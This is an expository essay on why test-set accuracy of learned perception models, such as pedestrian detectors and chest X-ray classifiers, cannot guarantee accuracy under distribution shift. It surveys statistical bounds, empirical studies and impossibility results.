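# Accuracy guarantees for learned perception under changed conditions: why they are out of reach and what can be assured instead

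## What a measured accuracy does and does not promise

Learned perception is the use of a trained model to turn sensor data into statements about the world, such as that a pedestrian stands thirty metres ahead or that the runway lies two degrees to the left. The data may come from a camera, a radar or a lidar (a scanner that measures distance by laser). To train a model on images, engineers collect examples, people label them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels on most of the examples. Nobody writes explicit rules for recognising a pedestrian. The engineers then measure the model's accuracy on further labelled images. When the model is later used on other streets, in other weather, or perhaps with a different camera, it is hard to know how well the measured accuracy predicts its accuracy there.

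In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) use the example of a car's pedestrian detector to distinguish development from operation. Developers have labels for only some situations, whereas in operation the detector meets whatever is on the road and nobody supplies the right answer. They treat accuracy on a test set as only one input to an estimate of how far to trust the detector in operation. They list seven sources of uncertainty, including gaps in the recorded scenes, disagreement among the people who label them, and sensors calibrated differently in service than during data collection.

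### What a test establishes

The simplest version of the detector predicts, yes or no, whether each image shows a pedestrian in the road ahead. A prediction that differs from the true label is an error, and the error rate is the probability of an error on a new image. The error rate depends on which images occur and how often. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training images, the ordinary test images and their labels are drawn. The deployment distribution is the distribution of images and true labels when the detector is in use. Theory papers usually call these the "source" and "target" distributions. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. Nobody can write down either distribution, and engineers have only samples from them.

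A test set is a sample of labelled images that played no part in building or choosing the detector. Suppose the engineers draw its n images independently, so that one image carries no information about the next. Each image then behaves like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with a probability equal to the true error rate, and the test amounts to estimating the bias from n tosses. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Copenhagen, works out how far such an estimate can be off. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed error lies below the true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ:

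true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images. At 95% confidence, the margin is the square root of ln(1/0.05)/20,000, or about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most about 3.2%. Halving the margin would take 40,000 images. The margin doesn't depend on the model, so it is the same for a network with billions of parameters as for a rule with a single threshold. The classifier's internals don't matter because the proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) fixes the classifier before drawing the held-out data, which makes the errors independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

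The 95% is the probability, over random draws of the test images, that the bound holds. An unlucky draw can make a poor detector look good, and nothing in the data would reveal it. The bound only limits how often this happens. It also requires that the detector be fixed beforehand, a condition that is easy to break. A team that runs 100 versions on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck, even if the images are labelled "test". Seldin shows that for M candidates the term ln(1/δ) has to become ln(M/δ), which for 100 versions widens the margin from 1.2 to about 1.9 points.

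For safety, 3.2% is far too high, and Hoeffding's bound is loose when errors are rare. A tighter bound is available when the test produces no failures. If the true failure rate were ε or more, the probability of n independent successes in a row would be at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn) and so falls below δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. About that many trials without a failure therefore show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure rate is below ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A test of 10,000 images without an error gives a bound of 0.03%, compared with 1.2% from Hoeffding's.

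If the target is modest, a failure adds a moderate number of runs to the test. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact version of this calculation to a simulated robot. Showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. Mechanical and electrical engineers have long used such demonstrations, and as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains, the simple form assumes that every run has the same probability of failure. Independent random draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, but runs along one street on one sunny afternoon satisfy it only for that street and similar afternoons.

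A camera running at 30 frames per second records 10,000 images in under six minutes, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent trials. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that little correlation remains after ten metres of driving, and use this to estimate how much labelled data would directly show that a car's perception is safe enough to beat human drivers. From German road statistics for 2019, they derive a lower estimate of 250 million kilometres per death caused by a human driver, or 25 billion frames at one frame per ten metres. They multiply this by 3 for the zero-failure rule, by 10 because they expect people to demand more of machines than of themselves, and by 2 because perception errors may use up only half of the permitted risk. Even in the best case, the test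 would therefore need 1.5 trillion labelled frames without a fatal failure. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Several of these factors are admittedly ad hoc, but no plausible adjustment would make the total feasible for a test campaign.

### Distribution-free and distribution-independent

Hoeffding's bound and the zero-failure rule hold regardless of how common rain is or whether errors cluster among children or cyclists, so statisticians call them distribution-free. Despite the name, they do assume that the test images and the future images come from the same distribution. Seldin lists this and independent sampling as the two assumptions behind every bound in his chapter on the subject, and adds that the results are not valid without them.

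It helps to write the two claims out:

- Distribution-free: pick any distribution P. If the test images and the deployment images both come from P, the bound holds.
- Distribution-independent: test on images from P, then deploy on images from any distribution Q whatever. The bound still holds.

Hoeffding's inequality supports the distribution-free claim. A buyer of a pedestrian detector would like the distribution-independent claim, but provably no method can deliver it in a useful form.

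The confusion is understandable, because the theorems usually use a single letter for the distribution of both the test data and the future data, which leaves the assumption that they agree unstated. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. A footnote in *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) describes the guarantee of PAC learnability (a standard definition of what it means for a problem to be learnable) as "independent of distribution". That is correct in the sense that the guarantee holds for every distribution P, but a reader from outside the field will naturally take it to cover a change from P to another distribution Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is clearer about a related technique, conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. He calls its guarantee "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free".

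Zhao also splits the error rate in deployment into the error rate under the training distribution plus a term for the change of distribution. A test bounds only the first term. An invented example shows how large the second can be. Suppose the detector errs on 1% of daytime images and 21% of night images, and 5% of the test images show night scenes. Its overall error rate is 2%, and a test of 10,000 images will probably come out near that. In a northern country where 60% of winter driving happens in the dark, its winter error rate is 13%, four times the bound, although the test was sound and the detector has not changed.

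### Three kinds of shift

The move to dark winters is an example of covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. An image that showed a pedestrian before the move would still show one after it. The detector's behaviour on each kind of image is also unchanged, so engineers who know the new mix can predict the 13% in advance by reweighting the old test results. They can do this only for kinds of image that the test set contains, so a test set without snow gives them no results to reweight for snowy images.

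Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes but its appearance stays the same. For example, pedestrians might appear in half of the images from a city centre and in 1% of those from a country road. Suppose that in both places a detector misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1% of the images without one. Its error rate falls from 3% in the city to about 1% in the country, but the share of its alarms that are false rises from about 1% to slightly more than half.

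*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report from a Berlin testing firm, describes two honest testers who measure different accuracies for the same classifier because their test sets contain different proportions of cats and dogs. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%, which either tester could have calculated by weighting the per-class results by that ratio. This correction requires knowing the real proportions, and it fails if the cats encountered in use look different from those in the test.

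Conditional shift means that the probability of a label given the same input changes. For example, in the city where engineers collected their data, a small upright blur at the kerb, a dozen pixels tall, was nearly always a person. In another town, where posts of human height line the kerbs, the same blur is usually a post. Reweighting the old data cannot help, because its labels are wrong for the new town. The change may not be visible in the images either, since the blur looks the same in both places. Only a second sensor, or someone who walks up to the object, can reveal that it is now usually a post.

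Real shifts rarely fit just one of these categories. A new camera at a new site may bring all of them at once. The definitions also overlap a little, because an ambiguous blur is less likely to be a pedestrian when pedestrians are rarer. Zhao treats the names as diagnostic language and considers the most common mistake to be naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. Deployment can also cause a shift. In Seldin's example, a model predicts congestion on a network link, but once operators reroute traffic because of its predictions, the predictions stop being true.

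### Guarantees that are worth nothing

Some guarantees hold under every possible distribution shift but are useless. A detector that always outputs "pedestrian" never misses one, in any town or weather, but a car that relied on it would never move. A detector that declines to answer on every image never gives a wrong answer. Zhao gives a medical example, a classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner and so keeps an excellent record on the images it accepts.

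For this reason, an error rate means little without the system's availability, which is the share of cases in which it answers rather than declining to. Some papers call this coverage. In the invented example above, the engineers could switch the detector off at night. Its error rate on the images it answers would then be 1% under both the test mix and the northern winter, so it would look robust. But its availability would drop from 95% under the test mix to 40% in the winter. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the car does in the other 60% of cases. For a detector that always answers, the error rate similarly needs to be read alongside the rate of false alarms, because braking hard on an empty road is also dangerous.

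We can therefore judge an assurance about learned perception by what it guarantees (including availability), what it assumes, what supports that assumption, and what happens when the assumption fails. The 3.2% bound is weak on the last two. The test images cannot show that the deployment images will resemble them, and if the deployment images differ, the detector keeps producing answers anyway.

Engineers can do better by limiting the claim to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as weather, light, place and speed, in which the system is meant to work. They can also add a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, outputs or conditions during operation and triggers rejection or a fallback. For example, Czarnecki and Salay mention a network that learns to reconstruct the training images and flags new images it reconstructs badly. Engineers can then use a safety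 case to explain why these measures suffice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

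## Accuracy on a second ImageNet test set and on data from new places

A test bounds a detector's error under the training distribution, but not how much error a change of distribution adds. Researchers can measure the added error afterwards by labelling images from the new conditions and running the old models on them. One of the mildest changes is to build a new test set by the same procedure as an existing one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers had by then used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers.

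### Collecting ImageNet's test images again

The original ImageNet team searched the photo-hosting site Flickr for each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the photographs that showed it. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps, using only photographs uploaded in a similar period and showing workers grids of 48 candidates with instructions based on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. Every grid also contained a few original test images, so that Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. They then drew ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, with selection frequencies matched to those of the original images in that class, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

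They ran more than 60 existing classifiers on the new images, from a method that predates deep networks to the best models of 2018. Most lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The most accurate fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When an answer counts as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, close to what the leading model had achieved five years earlier.

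An unlucky draw can't explain a fall of this size, because with 10,000 images the 95% margin is at most one point either way. Re-use of the old test set was the usual suspect. Researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet images for years, which is selection for luck on a grand scale. But later models had gone through more of this tuning, so they should have lost more than earlier ones, and in fact they lost slightly less. The results lie close to a straight line:

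accuracy on the new set ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on the old set − 20.2 points

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found a slope of 1.69. The ranking of the ImageNet models also changed little. The first became third, the fourth became first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. This evidence does not rule out that re-use inflated every model's score by the same amount, since that would not change the slope.

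Recht and colleagues think the images themselves are the main cause. They drew two more test sets from the same candidate pool, again with correct labels, but favoured images that workers had picked more often. With an average selection frequency of 0.73, as in the main experiment, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. At 0.85 it was 3.2 points below, and at 0.93 it was 2.1 points above. Changing how recognisable the images had to be therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks published after AlexNet.

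The matching procedure may account for part of the drop in accuracy. About ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency, and many raw Flickr results show the class poorly or not at all. A candidate with seven votes out of ten is therefore more likely to have received them by luck than an original test image with the same score, so the new images would be harder than their votes suggest. Either way, a team trying to match the old distribution with the original procedure and image source missed it by enough to change the measured accuracy by ten points. A car manufacturer entering a new country has much less control over the images its detector will receive.

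### New hospitals and new cameras

Patients and X-ray machines differ between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia and scored them by the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pure label shift does not change the AUC, because the AUC always compares one image with pneumonia to one without it.

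The network trained at NIH scored 0.750 on further NIH images and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on further Mount Sinai images and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. A third network, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, had the highest score in its own test, 0.931, but scored 0.815 in Indiana. With the alarm threshold set to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of the other images in its own test and 77% of them in Indiana. Even the 77% is optimistic, because the team chose the threshold using each test set's labels, which a hospital installing the model would not have.

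Much of the 0.931 came from pooling the two hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scores 0.861 using the hospital alone. A network can easily learn that rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

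To check that this was the cause, they built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on test data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had it, the network scored 0.899 on test data from those hospitals and 0.641 on data from Indiana. The other three training sets gave scores in between. Across all five, the higher the network scored on data from the two training hospitals, the lower it scored in Indiana, although the margins of error in Indiana are wide.

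Accuracy can also fall on new data from the same place. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution, the second of which extended almost a year further into the pandemic. The AUC was 0.76 on the set that had supplied the training images and 0.67 on the other.

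Camera traps, the fixed cameras that ecologists leave in the wild, allow a cleaner comparison. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with distribution shifts that arose in real use. One contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, and the task is to name the animal from 182 species. The score is the macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications for each species, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A standard network scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from the cameras used in training and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. Koh and colleagues split the cameras at random, so the new sites should be no harder on average than the old ones, and the 16-point drop is due to unfamiliar backgrounds, angles and light. Three training methods meant to reduce such losses scored 32.8, 23.9 and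 15.1 on the new cameras.

Koh and colleagues chose these ten datasets because accuracy dropped, so the datasets are not a fair sample of shifts. They also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location for object recognition in driving images. A change of place may therefore reduce accuracy a lot or hardly at all, and the developer doesn't know which until someone labels images from the new place.

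### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the pooled X-ray data, recognising the hospital improved the test score, so any training procedure that maximises the score will tend to produce a model that does this. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that remains even when the training data contain no such cue. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test. If these models rely on different features of the image, they can behave differently once the images change.

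To look for this, they trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet with the same data, code and settings. They changed only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. On the ordinary test the 50 networks had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The team then degraded the test images in several ways. On heavily pixelated images the average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. At that spread, a network one standard deviation above the average is almost five points more accurate than a network one standard deviation below it, because of the seed alone.

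Accuracy on ordinary test images did not usefully predict which networks would do well on degraded ones. Its correlation with accuracy on each kind of degraded image was too weak to distinguish from zero, and so were the correlations between accuracy on one kind of degradation and another. A network that handles pixelation well may therefore not handle motion blur well. The networks' answers also differed more often as the images became less familiar. Two of them gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that volunteers and paid contributors took of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

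D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern with a less artificial change than heavy pixelation, a new kind of medical camera. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random starting values. The versions' scores varied more on a kind of retinal camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of the versions were nearly identical in how closely their predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates on the four familiar kinds of camera, but they clearly differed on the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 images, though a significance test suggested that the small sample was not the whole explanation.

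Labelled images from the new conditions would help an engineer choose among such networks, but only if someone knows in advance what those conditions will be. A bigger test set of the ordinary kind would not help, because it would only measure more precisely an accuracy that is nearly the same for all of them.

### Accuracy on the line

More encouragingly, although Recht and colleagues' models all lost accuracy, their old scores predicted their new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern across many kinds of shift, in experiments with more than 3,000 trained models. For 219 ImageNet classifiers, a straight line relating old accuracy to new accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the second ImageNet test set. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on later years and scored on the region where they did worst, the figure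 was 98.4%. In further experiments on CIFAR-10, longer training, different settings and training sets of different sizes moved models along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, lay on the same line as deep networks.

These lines are straight only after a rescaling, for which Recht and colleagues offer a simple derivation. Suppose each image has a difficulty d, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the images gives

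accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill s. A second test set has a different μ and σ, but its transformed accuracy is also linear in s, so the two transformed accuracies are linear in each other. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true mechanism, but it shows that the regularity would need one number to describe how hard an image is for every model. A shift that made images harder for only some models would break it.

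Where the line holds, a developer can score a handful of models on labelled images from the new place, draw the line, and use it to predict any further model's accuracy there from its ordinary test score. The best model on the old data is then also the best choice for the new data. The developer still needs those labelled images because the position of the line differs from one shift to the next. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled images avoid this need but require further assumptions.

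Models pretrained on large and varied collections can do better than the line predicts. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network, Big Transfer, which was trained first on about 300 million images and then on ImageNet. It averaged 86.2% on ImageNet and 52.0% on ObjectNet, whereas ResNet-50 fell from 75.9% to 25.9%. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so these drops reflect a change of classes as well as a change of images. Big Transfer was both larger and more broadly trained than ResNet-50, and the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. The broad training also didn't remove underspecification, since the spread between copies was still five times as large on ObjectNet as on the ordinary test.

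Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining on ImageNet differed between datasets. Pretrained networks did better on satellite images from both the old and the new years, but they stayed on the same line as networks without pretraining. On the camera-trap images, they fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that the effect differs because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with an unfamiliar camera position, while satellite images are always taken from directly above.

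### Where the line breaks

The same paper reports a case with no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. The task is to detect whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and the new images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and whose staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strongly altering the training images at random reduced it but did not eliminate it.

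In other experiments the relation reverses. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, modified a set of satellite images so that the geographic region correlated with the type of building or land use, then randomly corrupted each training label with probability one half. They trained more than 400 networks. Among those that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy under the training distribution went with lower accuracy on the unmodified test images. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were not corrupted and, less closely, when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

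The explanation is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Some features carry the signal, and the rest are irrelevant to the class. To memorise a wrong label, the classifier has to use whatever irrelevant features make that one image distinctive. Suppose it ends up using m of them, each with a weight between τ and M in size, and suppose the shift changes only irrelevant features. If the shift tends to push against the weights, by an average of at least γ per unit of weight, it lowers the total by at least τγm on average. Independent random fluctuations of size σ in each feature partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of m. If no "yes" total was above C before the shift, and τγm exceeds C, then Sanyal and colleagues' bound is

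probability that a "yes" turns into a "no" ≥ 1 − exp( −(τγm − C)² / (2σ²M²m) )

With invented values of τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the bound is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. Each of these features has so little effect that an ordinary test may barely detect it. More data can reduce accuracy under the shift, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised accuracy under the training distribution but lowered it under the shift.

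The satellite experiment corrupted half of all labels, which is far from normal practice, and its link between region and label was also artificial. The reversal occurred only when the labels were noisy and the models memorised the noise. The experiment therefore shows that the line can reverse, but it is weak evidence about how often it does. Zech and colleagues' five X-ray training sets provide a second example with a different cause. Their networks became more accurate on data from the training hospitals by exploiting the difference in disease rates between them. Zech and colleagues engineered those differences, but the real difference between Mount Sinai and NIH was more than tenfold.

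### Vision models of 2025 and 2026

Recent vision models are usually general-purpose networks pretrained on very large image collections, with a small part added for each task. They have improved quickly on the standard shifted test sets. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network that learns from images without human labels, and reports gains over its predecessor DINOv2 of 13% on ObjectNet, 10% on a set of artistic and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and 6% on sketches of those classes. The strongest models trained on images paired with text now also outperform the best conventionally supervised classifier on ObjectNet. Because these test sets have been public for years and developers use them to compare models, they are better suited to showing progress than to predicting how much accuracy a model will lose on an untested shift.

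*PoseBench* (2026) reports less favourable results on a less familiar test, which measures how well a network's internal representation can retrieve images of an object in the same orientation, first among clean templates and then in real images. The retrieval score fell by 21% for DINOv2, 24% for DINOv3, 30% for CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and captions, and 40% for DeiT III, which learned from labelled images. The pretrained networks that learned without class labels mostly lost less than the two conventionally supervised ones, as the optimistic view would predict. But DINOv3 lost no less than the older DINOv2, despite its gains on ObjectNet. Together, the two papers support the claim that broad pretraining reduces the loss, but they give no evidence that the loss has disappeared. Neither tests a pedestrian detector in a new town, so its developer could not use their figures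 in place of labelled images from that town.

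## Why no method can guarantee accuracy under every shift

A developer moving a pedestrian detector to a new town can usually get images from that town long before anyone has labelled them, since one car with a camera records thousands in an hour. A small example shows that, in general, no method can work out the detector's error rate in the new town from these images and all the labelled images from the old town, however many unlabelled images it receives.

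### The same images with different error rates

Suppose the detector can detect only whether an image contains an upright shape. In the training distribution, half the scenes contain a pedestrian. The shape appears in 90% of the scenes with a pedestrian and in 30% of those without one, because posts and tree trunks are upright too. The detector reports a pedestrian whenever it finds the shape. In 100 typical scenes, the shape appears in 60. The detector misses 5 of the 50 pedestrians and raises 15 false alarms, an error rate of 20%.

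In the new town, the shape appears in only 36% of the images. Pedestrians may be rarer there, which would be a label shift. If a share p of the scenes contains a pedestrian, and the shape is as common as before in scenes of each class, then 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.36, which gives p = 10%. In 100 scenes, the detector would miss 1 of the 10 pedestrians and raise 27 false alarms in the other 90, so its error rate would be 28%.

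Alternatively, the town may have fewer upright objects of every sort, with each one as likely as before to be a pedestrian, which would be a covariate shift. In training, 45 of the 60 images with the shape showed a pedestrian (75%), as did 5 of the 40 images without it (12.5%). At the same rates, there would be 9 false alarms among the new town's 36 images with the shape and 8 missed pedestrians among the 64 without it. The error rate would be 17%, down from 20% in training.

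A conditional shift can produce any error rate at all. Let a be the share of images with the shape that show a pedestrian, and b the same share among images without it. Then

error rate = 0.36 × (1 − a) + 0.64 × b

The unlabelled images determine the 0.36 and the 0.64 but give no information about a and b. More images would only make the estimate of 36% more precise.

| Explanation | a | b | Error rate |
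|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 25% | 1.6% | 28% |
| Covariate shift | 75% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Every shape is a pedestrian, and there are no others | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Every shape is a post, and every other image has a pedestrian | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Unlabelled images can sometimes rule out an explanation. If the shape had appeared in only 20% of the new images, label shift alone could not have been the cause, because the shape would appear in 30% of scenes even in a town without pedestrians. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, because any mix of the kinds of images seen in training is compatible with unchanged label probabilities for each kind.

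### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the problem remains for inputs of any kind. This includes real images, where some of the many features may help to tell one explanation from another. The proof assumes that the developer knows the full training distribution, including labels, and exactly how often each input occurs in deployment, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data.

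Their Proposition 1 says that, without further assumptions about the classifier, this knowledge determines the accuracy in deployment if and only if it determines the probability of each label given each input there. Assumptions about the shift can help to determine those probabilities. One direction is immediate, since anyone who knows the inputs and the label probabilities can calculate the error rate of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities both fit what the developer knows. A classifier that answers "no" wherever the first set makes "yes" more likely than the second does, and "yes" wherever the first set makes it less likely, has a strictly higher error rate under the first set, so this knowledge does not determine its accuracy. In the pedestrian example, covariate shift makes a pedestrian more likely than label shift does on both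 kinds of image, so this classifier never reports one. It errs on 35% of the images under covariate shift and on 10% under label shift.

It follows directly that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). A method that receives the same data under two shifts must give the same estimate for both, even though the true accuracies differ. For the original detector, an estimate of 28% is right under label shift and wrong under covariate shift, and an estimate of 22.5%, the midpoint of the two true values, is wrong under both.

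Two explanations can still imply the same error rate for a particular classifier. If the shape had appeared in 10% of the scenes without a pedestrian, instead of 30%, the detector's error rate would have been 10% in training and after any label shift or covariate shift, so the developer would not need to know which had occurred. A conditional shift could still change the error rate to any value.

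Garg and colleagues describe estimating accuracy as being as hard as finding the best possible classifier, and the table shows why. Under covariate shift, 75% of the images with the shape show a pedestrian, so the detector is right to report one. Under label shift, only 25% do, and a detector that never reported a pedestrian would make fewer errors (10% instead of 28%), though it would be unsafe in a car. Anyone who could tell from the images how often the detector was wrong on each kind of image would also know how to correct it.

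### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Despite this result, estimates from unlabelled images can be quite accurate on many of the shifts that researchers have tried. The method that Garg and colleagues propose, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses the scores that a classifier gives to the possible answers. It has three steps:

1. Give each image a single confidence score, such as the classifier's probability for its top answer. Another choice is the negative entropy, which is high when nearly all the probability is on one answer.
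2. On labelled images from the training distribution that the classifier has not seen, measure the error rate, then choose a threshold so that the same share of images scores below it.
3. On the unlabelled deployment images, count the share that scores below this threshold. That share is the estimated error rate.

If a classifier makes 800 errors on 10,000 held-out images, for example, the threshold goes just above the 800 lowest scores. If 19% of the images from the new town score below it, the estimated error rate there is 19%. The estimate is right as long as there are as many correct answers below the threshold as wrong answers above it. Setting the threshold this way ensures this balance on the training distribution, and ATC relies on the balance persisting in deployment.

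Garg and colleagues report that ATC is typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On natural variants of ImageNet, such as Recht and colleagues' second test set, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 to 6.5 points for four older methods. One of the older methods trains the same network twice and estimates the error rate as the rate at which the two copies disagree. On satellite images from WILDS, ATC was off by 2.7 points and the best older method by 4.3. These figures are for the entropy score, after adjusting the network's confidence to match its accuracy on the training distribution.

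ATC's estimates were much less accurate when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, such as when a network that learned "dog" from some breeds is shown others. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. The older methods had even larger errors, but an estimate that may be off by 18 points is still of little use for a safety decision. A car's perception system might have the same problem with people in wheelchairs if its training images had none.

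Labelled data from other shifts did not solve this problem. Garg and colleagues took an older method, which estimates accuracy from the drop in average confidence, and used labelled images from shifts with familiar kinds of object to fit a line relating its estimates to true accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of object in one of the four datasets, this reduced the older method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but their own method, ATC, had an average error of only 10.2 points without such fitting. A relation fitted on one type of shift may therefore give poor estimates on another.

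Garg and colleagues state that ATC must fail on some shifts, because Corollary 1 applies to every method, including ATC. Its estimate depends only on the images and the classifier's scores, so in a town where the upright blur at the kerb is usually a post, the classifier's confidence about the blur is unchanged and ATC estimates no loss of accuracy. They also construct a subtler failure with a simple classifier that relies on one dependable feature and one that is only correlated with the label. ATC estimates the new accuracy correctly if only the correlation changes, but it can overestimate accuracy if the dependable feature becomes weaker, so that more inputs lie close to the classifier's decision boundary.

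### A bound with a term nobody can measure

A developer who can't have an estimate might settle for an upper bound. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no classifiers from some class H, for example all the networks one can get by changing the weights of a given design. For every classifier h in H,

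target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

The source error is the error rate under the training distribution, which an ordinary test estimates. The divergence D measures how much the source and target input distributions differ, in ways that classifiers in H can detect. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree with each other under the source distribution and how often they disagree under the target distribution. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

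To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most D. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

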